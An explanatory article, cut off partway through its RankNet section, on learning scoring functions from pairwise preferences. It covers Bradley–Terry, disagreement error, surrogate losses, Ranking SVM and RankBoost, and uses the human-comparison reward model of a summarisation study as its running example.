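# Learning a scoring function from pairwise preferences: disagreement error, least squares on pairs, and reward models trained on human comparisons

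## What it means to learn scores from comparisons

Learning scores from comparisons means showing people two items at a time, asking which is better, and using many such choices to give every item a number. Sorting by the number should put the items in the order people would have chosen. Both statistics and machine learning study this problem. Psychologists worked on it in the 1920s with samples of handwriting, and it also arises when search engines order web pages. AI developers now learn scores from people's opinions of a language model's answers and use them as a goal for further training.

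*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) is a typical case. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI paid freelance workers ("labelers") to read a post from the discussion site Reddit and two short summaries of it, then pick the better summary. They published 64,832 of these choices. A program that learns from them must score summaries that no labeler saw, so memorising the choices does not help. The choices are also noisy. Two labelers given the same pair picked the same summary 72% of the time, and even the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time on the pairs they checked. A majority vote of three labelers matched the researchers more often than a single labeler did (77% against 72%), but the team usually bought one vote per pair and spent the money on more pairs.

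An *item* is whatever receives a score, here a post together with one summary of it. A *scoring function* f gives each item x a number f(x). A *comparison* is one judgement that item i is better than item j, written (i, j) with the preferred item first. The *score gap* is the difference f(i) − f(j), which is positive when f gives the preferred item the higher score.

Labelers chose between summaries of the same post, but not between summaries of different posts. A *group* is a set of items that people may compare with each other, such as the summaries of one post or the documents that a search engine finds for one query. The *preference graph* has a point for every item and an arrow for every comparison, from the preferred item to the other. For the Reddit data, it consists of a great many small graphs with no arrows between them.

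### Ratings, clicks and choices

Some data arrive as scores. Viewers give films one to five stars, and assessors grade documents for relevance. Anyone who has scores can turn them into comparisons by drawing an arrow from each item to every lower-scored item in the same group. Five films with 5, 4, 4, 2 and 1 stars yield nine arrows, since the tied pair yields none.

The original scores cannot be recovered from comparisons alone. Nine comparisons among five films show which films are better, but not whether the best of them is any good. Airola (2011), in *Kernel-Based Ranking Methods for Learning and Performance Estimation*, makes this point about search engines, which can treat a clicked link as preferred to the links the user passed over. The click is evidence that one page suited the user better than the others on the list, but not that any of them suited the user well.

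Search engines use comparisons, even though they hold less information, because clicks provide them. With paid judges, the argument is that people find comparisons easier. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, came to the subject through taste tests, where a taster has no natural unit for reporting how pleasant a sauce is. He adds that judging is easier with few samples at once, because the senses tire. The quality of a summary has no natural unit either. Stiennon and colleagues chose comparisons over ratings for training, but they support the choice by citing other people's research, and they also had labelers rate the finished summaries on a seven-point scale for evaluation. The argument is sensible, but it does not show that comparisons make better training data.

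A comparison can also record the labeler's confidence. The labelers marked on a nine-point scale how sure they were that one summary was better than the other, but the training formula used only which summary they preferred.

### Predicting the score or getting the order right

A program can learn from scored data in two ways. In *pointwise training*, f is trained on one item at a time to bring f(i) close to the given score s(i), usually by pointwise regression, which penalises the squared error (f(i) − s(i))². In *pairwise training*, f is trained on two items from the same group to give the better one the higher score.

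A function can predict scores well and still rank items badly, or the reverse. Suppose three summaries of a post have given scores of 5, 6 and 7. One function scores them 105, 106 and 107, so its squared errors add up to 30,000, but it puts all three pairs in the right order. Another scores them 6.1, 6.0 and 5.9, so its squared errors add up to only 2.42, but it gets every pair backwards. The second function is far better for predicting ratings but the worst possible for sorting the summaries.

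The 105, 106 and 107 are the right scores with 100 added to each, and pairwise training cannot detect the addition. For any constant c,

(f(i) + c) − (f(j) + c) = f(i) − f(j),

so every score gap stays as it was, and so does anything a program computes from the gaps. Pointwise regression, which looks at f(i) − s(i), sees the whole shift as error.

The constant may even differ from group to group. Adding 100 to the score of every summary of one post and subtracting 7 from the score of every summary of another leaves all comparisons within each post unchanged, so a score of 2 from pairwise training has no meaning by itself. The comparisons also don't directly constrain how the scores of one post's summaries compare with those of another's, and any relation between them comes from the form of f. Stiennon and colleagues set the overall level by convention, shifting all scores after training so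 that the summaries written by the Reddit authors themselves averaged zero.

Pointwise training is still reasonable, because a function that predicts every score exactly also orders every pair correctly. Airola objects that its aim is too strict, since sorting needs only the order and pointwise regression also fits the values. Experiments are needed to measure how much this hurts the ranking in practice. When the data contain only comparisons, there is no s(i) to predict, so only the pairwise aim is possible.

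### The Bradley–Terry model

If labelers disagree about a quarter of the time, no set of scores can match every choice. It helps to have a rule that turns a score gap into a probability, so that an occasional choice of the lower-scored item is something to expect. The *Bradley–Terry model* is the most common such rule:

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(f(i) − f(j)))).

A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5. A gap of 1 gives 0.73, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. (The 0.73 should not be confused with the labelers' 72% agreement. Two independent judges who each pick the better item with probability 0.73 agree only 61% of the time, because both have to land on the same side. An agreement of 72% would need a probability of about 0.83, or a gap of 1.6, if all pairs were equally hard.)

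The idea behind the formula dates to 1927, when the psychologist Thurstone showed in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* how to derive scale values for things like handwriting specimens from judgements of "better" or "worse". He assumed that the excellence a judge perceives in a specimen varies from look to look, following a normal distribution, and that the judge prefers whichever specimen seems better at that moment. How often judges prefer one specimen to another then determines the distance between them on the scale, whose origin is arbitrary. Ernst Zermelo introduced the logistic formula above in his work on chess players in the late 1920s, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952.

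Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) point out in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* that Thurstone's normal curve and the logistic curve usually give very similar fits. One reason to prefer the logistic is that its odds multiply. If judges favour i over j by 2 to 1 and j over k by 3 to 1, the model predicts they will favour i over k by 6 to 1. If odds multiply this way for every three items, and each item has a single strength, the preference probabilities must follow the logistic formula.

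The model can predict the outcome of comparisons that nobody made, as a taste test that Bradley works through shows. Tasters made 372 comparisons among four versions of a product, but nobody compared version 3 with version 4. Bradley fits the scores by *maximum likelihood*, which means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. He then scales the strengths exp(f) of versions 1 to 4 so that they add up to 1: 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. From the last two strengths, the model predicts that tasters would prefer version 3 to version 4 with probability 0.62. The model also fits the observed comparisons closely. For example, it predicts that version 2 would beat version 1 about 116 times in 140, and version 2 won 112 times.

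The prediction is possible because versions 3 and 4 were both compared with versions 1 and 2, so a chain of comparisons connects them. If the preference graph had two disconnected pieces, adding a constant to every score in one piece would not change the score difference between any compared pair, so the data could not determine how scores in one piece compare with scores in the other.

The taste test yields scores for four recipes but no way to score a fifth. The score for a Reddit summary has to come from its text. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes replacing the separate score for each item with one function of the item's features, so that the same formula also covers prompts and responses that nobody has compared. A *reward model*, the scoring function that AI developers train on human judgements and then use as a training goal, usually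 has this form.

Describing each item by one number is a strong assumption, because n items form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, each with its own probability, and the scores supply only n − 1 free numbers to account for them. For ten items, that is 9 numbers for 45 probabilities. No scoring function can represent preferences that run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors; it can get at most two of the three rules right. Pooling people with different tastes causes a less obvious problem. In an example from the 1952 paper, which Bradley repeats, two judges tasted roast pork from hogs on three diets. When each judge is fitted separately, the probability of preferring diet 2 to diet 1 is 0.90 for one and 0.36 for the other. Fitting both together gives 0.63, which describes neither judge well.

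### Loss, surrogate loss, regularisation and kernels

A *loss* is a number that measures how badly a function's output fits the data, and training is a search for a function with a small loss. For sorting, the obvious loss is *disagreement error*, the share of comparisons that the scores put in the wrong order. Most training methods adjust a function a little at a time in whichever direction lowers the loss. Disagreement error is awkward to minimise this way because a small adjustment usually leaves it unchanged, and it jumps when a pair switches order.

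The remedy is a *surrogate loss*, a smooth or convex function that the program minimises in place of the disagreement error. (A convex function has the shape of a bowl, so a search that goes downhill cannot get stuck in a false bottom.) The Bradley–Terry model supplies one. Take minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the choice the judge made:

log(1 + exp(−score gap)).

This loss is 1.31 for a gap of −1, 0.69 for a gap of 0 and 0.31 for a gap of 1. Stiennon and colleagues trained their reward model to minimize its average over their comparisons.

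A surrogate loss can rank scoring functions differently from the error it replaces. For example, on two comparisons, a scoring function with gaps of 0.1 on both makes no mistakes and has a total surrogate loss of 1.29. Another function, with gaps of 3 and −0.1, gets one comparison wrong but has a total surrogate loss of 0.79, so a program that minimises the surrogate will choose it over the first.

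The same loss has another weakness. It keeps falling as the gap grows, so if one item wins all its comparisons, the best score for that item is infinite. More generally, a flexible enough function can fit the accidents of its training data perfectly and do badly on anything new. Airola gives the example of a polynomial of degree m − 1, which can pass through any m points with distinct inputs, whatever their labels. *Regularisation* adds a price for complexity, so that the program minimises

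loss(f) + λ‖f‖²,

where the norm ‖f‖ measures how complicated f is and λ > 0 sets the price. If f is a weighted sum of features, ‖f‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Large score gaps need large weights, so the penalty also keeps the unbeaten item's score finite.

A *kernel* is a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two items are. The Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), with γ > 0, is 1 for identical items and close to 0 for distant ones. Formally, k has to equal the inner product of x and x′ after some mapping into a space of features, possibly one with infinitely many dimensions. The program never has to carry out that mapping, because of a result known as the representer theorem: the function that minimises the regularised loss over m training items always has the form

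f(x) = a₁k(x, x₁) + … + aₘk(x, xₘ).

Learning f then reduces to finding m coefficients. If K is the m × m matrix of similarities between the training items, and a is the column of coefficients, the scores of the training items are Ka and the penalty is λaᵀKa. Kernels let the ranking methods of the 2000s learn nonlinear functions with the algebra of linear models. Stiennon and colleagues didn't need kernels because their scoring function is a large language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. The surrogate loss depends on f only through the score gaps, so it applies to either kind of function.

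## 1997–2007: counting the pairs in the wrong order

Surrogate losses stand in for the disagreement error, so it helps to see exactly what that error counts. For k comparisons (i, j), it is

(1/k) Σ H(f(j) − f(i)),

where H(a) is 1 if a is positive, ½ if a is zero and 0 if a is negative. A comparison adds 1 to the sum if the preferred item has the lower score, ½ if the scores tie, and nothing if the order is right.

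Suppose four items have true scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and f gives them 1, 3, 2 and 4. They form six pairs, and f puts only the middle two items in the wrong order. Its disagreement error is 1/6, or 0.167, and its *pair accuracy*, which is one minus the error, is 0.833. A function that gives every item the same score has an error of 0.5, and so do random scores on average.

In *Learning to Order Things* (1999), Cohen, Schapire and Singer used this measure to train programs that sort. They had presented a short version at a conference in 1997. One example is a mail program. If a user opens the third email in a list first, the program should probably have put it higher.

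The name "disagreement error" comes from Dekel, Manning and Singer (2003), in *Log-Linear Models for Label Ranking*. They allow the arrows in a preference graph to form cycles. One of their graphs has five items and eight arrows: 1→2, 1→4, 1→5, 2→3, 3→1, 3→5, 5→2 and 5→4. The order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 contradicts 3→1, 5→2 and 5→4, so its error is 3/8. The order 3, 1, 5, 2, 4 contradicts only 2→3, so its error is 1/8. No order can do better, because 1, 2 and 3 form a cycle.

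Papers differ in the details. Dekel and colleagues count a tie as a full error. They also work out the share of wrong arrows separately for each group, which gives small groups more weight. If f gets the only comparison in one group wrong and all nine in another right, the error is 0.1 over the pooled comparisons but 0.5 as an average over groups. Pahikkala and colleagues, in a 2009 paper that Airola reprints in his dissertation, write the error with a sign function,

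(1/2k) Σ (1 − sign(f(i) − f(j))),

where the sign is 1 for a positive gap and −1 otherwise, so a tie is again a full error. Other authors add up ½|sign(s(i) − s(j)) − sign(f(i) − f(j))| over all ordered pairs and never divide by the number of pairs. On that scale the four-item example scores 2 instead of 0.167.

Dekel and colleagues also tried stricter measures. Their *domination error* is the share of items with outgoing arrows that fail to rank above everything they beat, which is 2/4 for the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. They trained programs to rank topic labels for about 66,000 Reuters news articles, using a smooth substitute for each measure in turn. The program trained for domination error had an average disagreement error of 0.049 on new articles, while the one trained for disagreement error had 0.063. This is only one data set, but it suggests that the training goal most like the test measure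 is not always the best one.

### Kendall's tau and the ROC curve

Statisticians have long counted misordered pairs to compare two rankings. The Kendall tau distance is the number of pairs that two orders arrange differently, which is 1 in the four-item example. Kendall's tau coefficient is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the number of pairs. Without ties,

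tau = 1 − 2 × disagreement error,

so the example has a tau of 0.667. Pair accuracy has another name too: *Learning to rank*, a tutorial for ranking software from the University of Turku, uses "concordance index".

If the items fall into just two classes, such as relevant and irrelevant documents, pair accuracy equals the *area under the ROC curve*, or AUC. For each score threshold, the curve plots the share of relevant documents above it against the share of irrelevant ones above it. The area under the curve is the probability that a random relevant document scores higher than a random irrelevant one, with ties counted as half. If two relevant documents score 0.9 and 0.4, and three irrelevant ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, only one of the six mixed pairs is in the wrong order (0.4 against 0.7), so the AUC is 5/6.

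AUC is harder to inflate than the share of documents a program classifies correctly. If 95% of documents are irrelevant, a program that calls everything irrelevant is right 95% of the time, but its AUC is 0.5.

### Why a program cannot simply minimise the count

In the four-item example, lowering the second item's score from 3 doesn't change the error until the score reaches 2, where the item ties with the third and the error halves to 0.083. Just below 2, the error is zero. The gradient is zero everywhere except at these jumps, where it is undefined, which is why ranking methods from 1999 onwards mostly replaced the count with a hinge, exponential or logistic loss.

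Another approach is to search through the possible orders without using gradients. Ten items have 3,628,800 orders and twenty have more than 2 × 10¹⁸, so trying them all soon becomes impractical. If the comparisons come from given scores, no search is needed because sorting by those scores satisfies every comparison, but the problem becomes difficult when comparisons conflict.

Cohen and colleagues proved that finding the order that agrees best with an arbitrary set of weighted preferences is *NP-hard*. A fast method that always found it would also give fast methods for a huge family of other problems, and nobody has found one for any of the hard problems in that family. (Whether an order reaches a given level of agreement is a yes-or-no question, and they show that this version is NP-complete.)

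Their proof starts from a puzzle about seating people around a table so that, for every triple (a, b, c) on a given list, the three appear clockwise in the order a, b, c, starting from any of them. Computer scientists already knew that this puzzle was NP-complete. The proof turns it into a ranking problem by replacing each triple with the comparisons a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. No order satisfies all three. The orders abc, bca and cab, which are the same seating read from different starting points, satisfy two, while cba, bac and acb satisfy only one. With m triples, some order therefore satisfies 2m comparisons exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a method that always found the best order quickly would also solve the puzzle quickly.

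The problem stays hard in more orderly settings. In *An Active Learning Algorithm for Ranking from Pairwise Preferences*, Ailon considers the case where every pair has exactly one winner. Computer scientists call this problem "minimum feedback arc set in tournaments", and it is NP-hard as well. (The best order itself is the Kemeny order.)

Cohen and colleagues did, however, find an easy special case, in which the preferences are a weighted vote among sources that each divide the items into two classes, "good" and "bad". Sorting the items by the total weight of the sources that call each one good gives an order that agrees with the heavier vote on every pair, so no other order can do better. The problem becomes NP-hard when the sources use three grades instead of two.

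A scoring function usually has a restricted form, such as a weighted sum of features, and finding the weights with the lowest error can be hard, apart from any conflicts among the comparisons. Dekel and colleagues note that their task includes ordinary classification problems that are NP-complete.

### Learning a function of two items

Cohen and colleagues split the work into two stages. The program first learns a function PREF(u, v), which is near 1 if item u should come before item v, near 0 if v should come before u, and ½ if the order is unknown. Given a new list, it then computes PREF for every pair and looks for the order that agrees best with the results.

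In their version, PREF is a weighted vote among "ranking experts", such as different search engines. All experts start with equal weight. After each query, the user supplies some comparisons, and the program multiplies each expert's weight by β raised to the power of that expert's disagreement error, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1. If β = 0.5 and there are two experts, one that orders every pair correctly and one that orders every pair wrongly, their weights move from ½ each to ⅔ and ⅓. For this β, the total error of PREF over all queries is at most 1.39 times the best single expert's total plus 2 ln N, where N is the number of experts. For 16 experts, 2 ln N is about 5.5, which matters little after several hundred queries.

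PREF is not yet an order. To measure what an order loses, Cohen and colleagues define DISAGREE as the sum of 1 − PREF(u, v) over all pairs in which the order puts u above v. If PREF(u, v) is 0.8, putting u first adds 0.2 and putting v first adds 0.8. They then show that the order's disagreement error on the user's comparisons is at most

error of PREF + DISAGREE / number of comparisons.

The bound shows why both stages matter, but it can be very loose, because DISAGREE covers every pair while users may compare only a few. Suppose a user makes 99 comparisons, preferring one page to each of 99 others. The 100 pages form 4,950 pairs. If each pair adds 0.1 to DISAGREE, the second term alone is 5, even though the error can't exceed 1.

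Since the best order is impractical to compute, the program uses a *greedy* algorithm to find a good one. The algorithm adds up how strongly each item beats the others, subtracts how strongly they beat it, and puts the item with the largest difference first. It then removes that item, recomputes the differences and repeats. On the eight-arrow graph, the differences for items 1 to 5 are 2, −1, 1, −2 and 0, so item 1 goes first. Items 5 and 2 follow, and then 3 and 4 tie. The order 1, 5, 2, 3, 4 contradicts two arrows, while the best order contradicts one.

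The greedy order always achieves at least half the agreement of the best order. At each step, the differences add up to zero, so the largest is never negative, and the item placed on top wins at least as much weight as it loses. Over all steps, the greedy order therefore satisfies at least half the total weight, and the best order cannot satisfy more than the total.

Half is a weak guarantee, because anyone can match it by taking a random order and its reverse and keeping the better of the two, as Cohen and colleagues point out. They also give a family of graphs on which the greedy algorithm may get barely half the arrows right, even though the graphs have no circles and so a perfect order exists.

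The improved algorithm first groups the items into clusters. Two items belong to the same cluster if a chain of preferences leads from each to the other. All conflicts lie inside clusters, so the program can order the clusters without violating any preference between them. It then orders the items within each cluster separately, trying every order if the cluster is small. In the eight-arrow graph, item 4 is never preferred to another item, so it goes last. The other four items form a cluster with only 24 possible orders, and the best is 3, 1, 5, 2. On random graphs of up to nine items, the improved algorithm came within about 5% of the best agreement.

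For a more realistic test, Cohen and colleagues had the program look for home pages by combining different phrasings of a query to the search engine AltaVista. They used 16 phrasings for machine learning researchers and 22 for universities. The figures below are the average position of the right page, so lower is better.

| | Researchers (210 searches) | Universities (290 searches) |
|---|---|---|
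| Name alone | 7.7 | 14.4 |
| Best single phrasing | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| Learned combination | 4.9 | 7.8 |

The combination did much better than the plain name but only slightly better than the best phrasing, and in searches for researchers one phrasing put the right page first more often than the combination did (119 times against 114). Simulated clicks, which show only that the right page is better than the pages listed above it, gave the same average positions as full feedback, but real clicks would be noisier.

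### Sorting with a random pivot

The greedy algorithm calls PREF on every pair, which takes 499,500 calls for 1,000 items. *An Efficient Reduction of Ranking to Classification* (Ailon and Mohri, 2007) replaces it with QuickSort, a standard sorting method from 1961. QuickSort picks a random item as the *pivot*, puts every item that PREF prefers to the pivot on the left and the rest on the right, and then sorts each side the same way. The expected number of calls grows as n log n, and is about 11,000 for 1,000 items without circles. If only the top k items matter, the program can skip most of the sorting, and the number of calls grows as k log k + n.

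QuickSort normally assumes that preferences never form cycles, but Ailon and Mohri showed that it works well even when they do. Suppose a function h picks a winner from any two items. Whatever the true order, QuickSort using h makes on average at most twice as many mistakes as h itself. If the true order only separates the items into two classes, it makes on average exactly as many mistakes as h.

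For example, suppose h prefers document A to B, B to C and C to A, but only A is relevant. Then h makes one mistake, because it prefers C to A. With A as the pivot, QuickSort returns C, A, B, which also has one mistake. With B as the pivot it returns A, B, C, which has none, and with C as the pivot it returns B, C, A, which has two. The average over the three pivots is one mistake.

A deterministic method, one that doesn't use chance, must pick one order for this circle, say A, B, C. If C is the only relevant document, that order makes two mistakes while h makes one. For any order, some choice of relevant document doubles the mistakes in this way, so no deterministic method can guarantee a factor below two. Balcan and colleagues had already proved that sorting items by their number of wins guarantees a factor of two.

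Ailon and Mohri also compare the QuickSort order with h itself, which is how Cohen and colleagues judged their greedy order. On average, the QuickSort order contradicts h at most three times as often as the best order does. When h contains no circles, the best order never contradicts it, so the QuickSort order doesn't either. The guarantee for the greedy order is much weaker. It limits the disagreement error only to ½ plus half the best order's error, which allows an error of 0.5 even when a perfect order exists. But the QuickSort guarantees hold only on average over random pivots, so a single run can be worse.

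Unless all those other problems are easy too, NP-hardness rules out a fast method for finding the exact best order, but it doesn't rule out a fast method for finding an order that comes close. In 2007, Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy found a method that gets within any chosen percentage of the fewest possible contradictions, though its running time grows very quickly as the percentage shrinks. It may also need every comparison. Ailon later adapted it to choose which pairs to ask people about, so that the number of questions grows only a little faster than the number of items.

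### One score or a function of two items

A scoring function avoids the second stage, because sorting by the scores gives the order. It needs one evaluation per item, and it can score an item on its own. But scores are always *transitive*, meaning that if i scores higher than j and j scores higher than k, then i scores higher than k. A scoring function therefore fails on rock-paper-scissors, where its disagreement error is at least 1/3.

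A two-item function can represent all three rules, which Ailon and Mohri argue is useful if the program only ever has to rank some of the items at a time. If each list contains just two of the three items, a two-item function can get every list right, while any scoring function gets at least one of the three possible lists wrong. The two-item function doesn't help if the program has to put rock, paper and scissors in one list, since every such list breaks a rule.

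How useful this freedom is depends on where the circles come from. Comparisons derived from scores cannot contain any. When people make the comparisons, Airola thinks it is often reasonable to treat circles as noise, in which case a function that reproduces them is learning mistakes. The case for two-item functions is stronger when the circles are real, as they are between strategies in a game.

The early papers don't show that the freedom improves rankings in practice. Cohen and colleagues compared their program only with the individual search phrasings, not with a scoring function trained on the same comparisons. Ailon and Mohri proved theorems but ran no experiments. In 2011, Airola reported that the two-item approach had not become popular for ranking. He blamed the awkward step of turning pairs into an order and the number of training pairs, which can grow with the square of the number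 of items.

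## 1999–2005: smooth losses in place of the count

The disagreement error charges the same amount for every misordered pair, however large the mistake. The ranking methods of 1999 to 2005 charge each comparison according to its score gap instead. Write z for the gap f(i) − f(j), where i is the preferred item. Three losses became common:

- hinge: max(0, 1 − z)
- exponential: exp(−z)
- logistic: log(1 + exp(−z))

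All three losses are convex and never increase as the gap grows. If f is a weighted sum of features, they are also convex in the weights.

| Score gap | −2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Hinge | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exponential | 7.39 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Logistic | 2.13 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.02 |

The slope of a loss determines how strongly training pushes a pair's scores apart. At a gap of −2, the slope is −1 for the hinge, −0.88 for the logistic and −7.39 for the exponential. Exponential training therefore concentrates on the worst pairs, which is risky if some of them are mislabelled. With this loss, one comparison with a gap of −5 adds as much loss as 148 ties. The hinge and logistic losses grow roughly linearly for badly wrong pairs, so a mislabelled comparison affects training about as much as any other badly wrong one.

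For pairs already in the right order, the hinge loss has zero slope once the gap between their scores reaches 1. The slopes of the exponential and logistic losses never reach zero, but at a gap of 4 they are only about −0.02.

The losses also differ when judges disagree about a single pair. Suppose nine of ten judges prefer i. With no penalty on large scores, the logistic loss is lowest at a gap of 2.20, which is the log of the 9-to-1 odds, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The exponential loss is lowest at half that gap, 1.10, and the hinge loss at 1. If six of the ten prefer i, the best gap falls to 0.41 for the logistic loss and 0.20 for the exponential loss, but stays at 1 for the hinge loss. A gap learned with the hinge loss therefore carries little information about the size of the majority.

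The hinge and exponential losses are never below the count, so if the average of either over the comparisons is 0.1, at most 10% of the comparisons are in the wrong order. The logistic loss with natural logarithms doesn't give this guarantee, because a gap of −0.1 gives a loss of only 0.74 while the count is 1. Dividing the loss by log 2 restores the bound. This doesn't change which function has the lowest loss, unless there is a regularisation term whose weight must be rescaled to match. An upper bound is informative only when the loss is small. Theorists later took up the separate question of whether minimising a surrogate leads to the best order.

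### Ranking SVM

A *support vector machine*, or SVM, separates two classes of points with a flat boundary chosen to leave a wide margin on either side. In *Support Vector Learning for Ordinal Regression* (1999), Herbrich, Graepel and Obermayer used an SVM to learn grades such as "irrelevant", "partially relevant" and "relevant", which have an order but no fixed distances between them.

Their method turns ranking into classification. Let x(i) be the list of features of item i, and let f be a weighted sum of features with weights w. Then

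f(i) − f(j) = w·x(i) − w·x(j) = w·(x(i) − x(j)).

So f orders the pair correctly exactly when w gives the difference x(i) − x(j) a positive value. Suppose the preferred item has features (3, 1) and the other has (1, 2), so the difference is (2, −1). Weights of (1, 1) give it a value of 1 and order the pair correctly, but weights of (1, 3) give it a value of −1 and reverse the order. Finding good weights for ranking is the same task as finding a boundary that puts all such differences on its positive side.

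The SVM asks for a little more than a positive gap. For every comparison it requires

w·(x(i) − x(j)) ≥ 1 − ξ, with ξ ≥ 0,

and it minimises ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξ. The slack ξ is the amount by which a comparison falls short of a gap of 1, and C sets the price of falling short. For given weights, the smallest slack allowed is max(0, 1 − z), which is the hinge loss. Dividing by C gives the familiar form, total loss plus λ‖w‖², with λ = 1/(2C). The requirement of a gap of 1 would mean nothing without the penalty, because doubling the weights doubles every gap.

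Kernels also work here, because training uses only inner products between differences of items. Each of these expands into four inner products between items, which a kernel can replace. The learned function still scores one item at a time.

Herbrich and colleagues tested the method on artificial points with five grades, using training sets of 5 to 45 points. It made far fewer pair errors than an SVM that treated the grades as unrelated classes. But its results were almost the same as those of an SVM that predicted the grade as a number, which is evidence against a general advantage for pairs. Their other test used only 107 real documents, all for one medical query, and left out the SVM that predicted numbers.

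### Comparisons from search clicks

In 2002, Joachims applied the same idea to web search in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*. He compared only results for the same query and took the preferences from users' clicks.

Joachims cites data from a university search engine to show that clicks are only relative judgements. The average position of the clicked links was between 6.0 and 6.3 for three retrieval methods, even though people judged the methods to be quite different in quality. Users seem to click on the most promising of the links they see.

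The positions of the clicked links are more informative. If a user reads from the top and clicks on link 3 but not link 2, the user has probably seen both and preferred link 3. Joachims therefore treats a clicked link as preferred to every unclicked link above it. Clicks on links 1, 3 and 7 yield five comparisons, with link 3 preferred to link 2, and link 7 preferred to links 2, 4, 5 and 6.

Under this rule, every comparison puts a link above one that the search engine had listed higher, so reversing the whole list would satisfy all of them. Joachims therefore added 50 comparisons for each clicked link, in which it beats a randomly chosen candidate. These did not come from users, but he expected most of them to be true, and they kept the learned ranking fairly close to the original rankings.

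For his experiments, Joachims built Striver, a search engine that collected results from Google, MSNSearch, Excite, AltaVista and Hotbot and reordered them. Its features included each page's position in the five lists, how well the query matched the title and address, and about 20,000 details of the address, such as its country code. Trained on up to 80 of his own queries, the method got about 10% of the comparisons from his other queries wrong. Google and MSNSearch did much worse, but the test was hard for them because Joachims had collected the clicks on a merged list of their results, and a skipped link counts against the list that showed it.

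The test with other people is better evidence. About 20 researchers and students at the University of Dortmund used Striver for their ordinary searches in the autumn of 2001. After Striver had collected 260 queries with clicks, Joachims trained a ranking function on them and compared it with three other rankings. For each comparison, Striver merged the two rankings so that a user reading down the page always saw almost equally many top links from each, with nothing to show which ranking a link came from. Joachims then compared how many clicks each ranking's top links received. "Toprank" simply merges results by listing every engine's first result, then every engine's second, and so on.

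| Rival | Learned ranking got more clicks | Rival got more clicks | Equal or no clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 29 | 13 | 46 |
| MSNSearch | 18 | 4 | 18 |
| Toprank | 21 | 9 | 22 |

All three differences are statistically significant at the 95% level. They show that a few hundred queries were enough to adapt a ranking to this group, but not that the method could replace a search engine. The learned function relied on results from competing search engines, and being in Google's top ten had the second-largest weight of all its features. The users were also unusually alike, and the function raised the scores of pages from the scientific archive CiteSeer, which would make little sense for the general public.

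### RankBoost

*Boosting* combines many crude rules into one accurate rule. Freund, Iyer and colleagues (2003) adapted it to comparisons in *An Efficient Boosting Algorithm for Combining Preferences* and called the result RankBoost. Each crude rule is a function h that gives every item a 0 or a 1. To recommend films to Alice, for example, h might be 1 for every film that another viewer, Bob, rated above 0.6.

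RankBoost keeps a weight for every comparison, and the weights add up to 1. In each round, it does the following:

1. It looks for a rule h that orders the heavily weighted comparisons well.
2. It gives the rule a coefficient α = ½ log(R/W), where R is the total weight of the comparisons that h orders correctly and W is the total weight of those it gets wrong.
3. It multiplies the weight of each comparison by exp(−α(h(i) − h(j))) and divides all the weights by their new sum, Z.

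Suppose there are six comparisons with equal weights, and h gets four right, one wrong and one tied. Then α = ½ log 4 = 0.69. The weights of the four correct comparisons halve, the weight of the wrong one doubles and the weight of the tied one stays the same. The new weights sum to Z = 5/6. Dividing by Z gives each correct comparison a weight of 0.1, the tied one 0.2 and the wrong one 0.4. The wrong comparison now weighs as much as the four correct ones together, so using the same rule again would gain nothing, and the next round needs a rule that helps with the remaining mistakes.

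The final score of an item is the sum of α × h(x) over all rounds. Each comparison's final weight is its starting weight times exp(−score gap), divided by the product of all the Zs. Since the final weights add up to 1, the average exponential loss, weighted by the starting weights, equals the product of the Zs. The exponential loss is never below the count, so the share of comparisons in the wrong order (with ties as full errors) cannot exceed that product. If Z were 5/6 in every round, the bound after ten rounds would be 0.162. With six equally weighted comparisons, any mistake would make the error at least 1/6, or 0.167, so all six would have to be in the right order.

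The formula gives the α that minimizes Z. In their experiments, Freund and colleagues used an approximation of this formula, which made the search for rules faster.

RankBoost was first tried on the home-page searches of Cohen and colleagues. For universities, RankBoost put the right page at position 7.7 on average, compared with 8.2 for the best single phrasing of the query, but the best phrasing put it first more often (112 times, compared with 95).

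The film experiment was larger, using 2.8 million ratings from EachMovie, a recommendation service of the Digital Equipment Corporation. For each of 2,000 target viewers, RankBoost learned from half of the films the viewer had rated, then ranked the other half. It built its rules from the ratings of 100 to 2,000 other people. With the larger numbers of other viewers, RankBoost had the lowest disagreement error of the four methods tested. With 100 or 200, it was about as good as a simple method that weights other viewers by how similar their ratings are to the target viewer's. Linear regression, which predicted the target viewer's ratings from the others', was barely better than random guessing.

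The experiment cannot show how much of RankBoost's advantage came from training on pairs rather than on individual ratings, because the regression was also a weak baseline. EachMovie users rated about 46 films on average, so a typical target viewer supplied about 23 ratings for training, while the regression had at least 100 coefficients to fit. It could usually reproduce the training ratings exactly, including their errors. It also used the raw ratings, whereas RankBoost's rules used only the order of each person's ratings, which helps when some people rate more generously than others.

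### RankNet

Tesauro (1988), in *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training*, had already trained a neural network to choose backgammon moves by comparing them. The network took two possible moves as input, and its target output was an expert's judgement of which was better. Tesauro reported much better play from much smaller networks than before, and found a way to design the network so that its choices always formed a consistent order.

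In *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005) built RankNet, a network for a commercial search engine. RankNet scores one document at a time. Only the loss involves two documents, because it depends on the difference between their scores. The researchers chose this design because running a network on every pair of search results would take too long.

RankNet uses the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the gap into a probability P that i should rank above j, and compares it with a target probability T. The loss is

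−T log P − (1 − T) log(1 − P).

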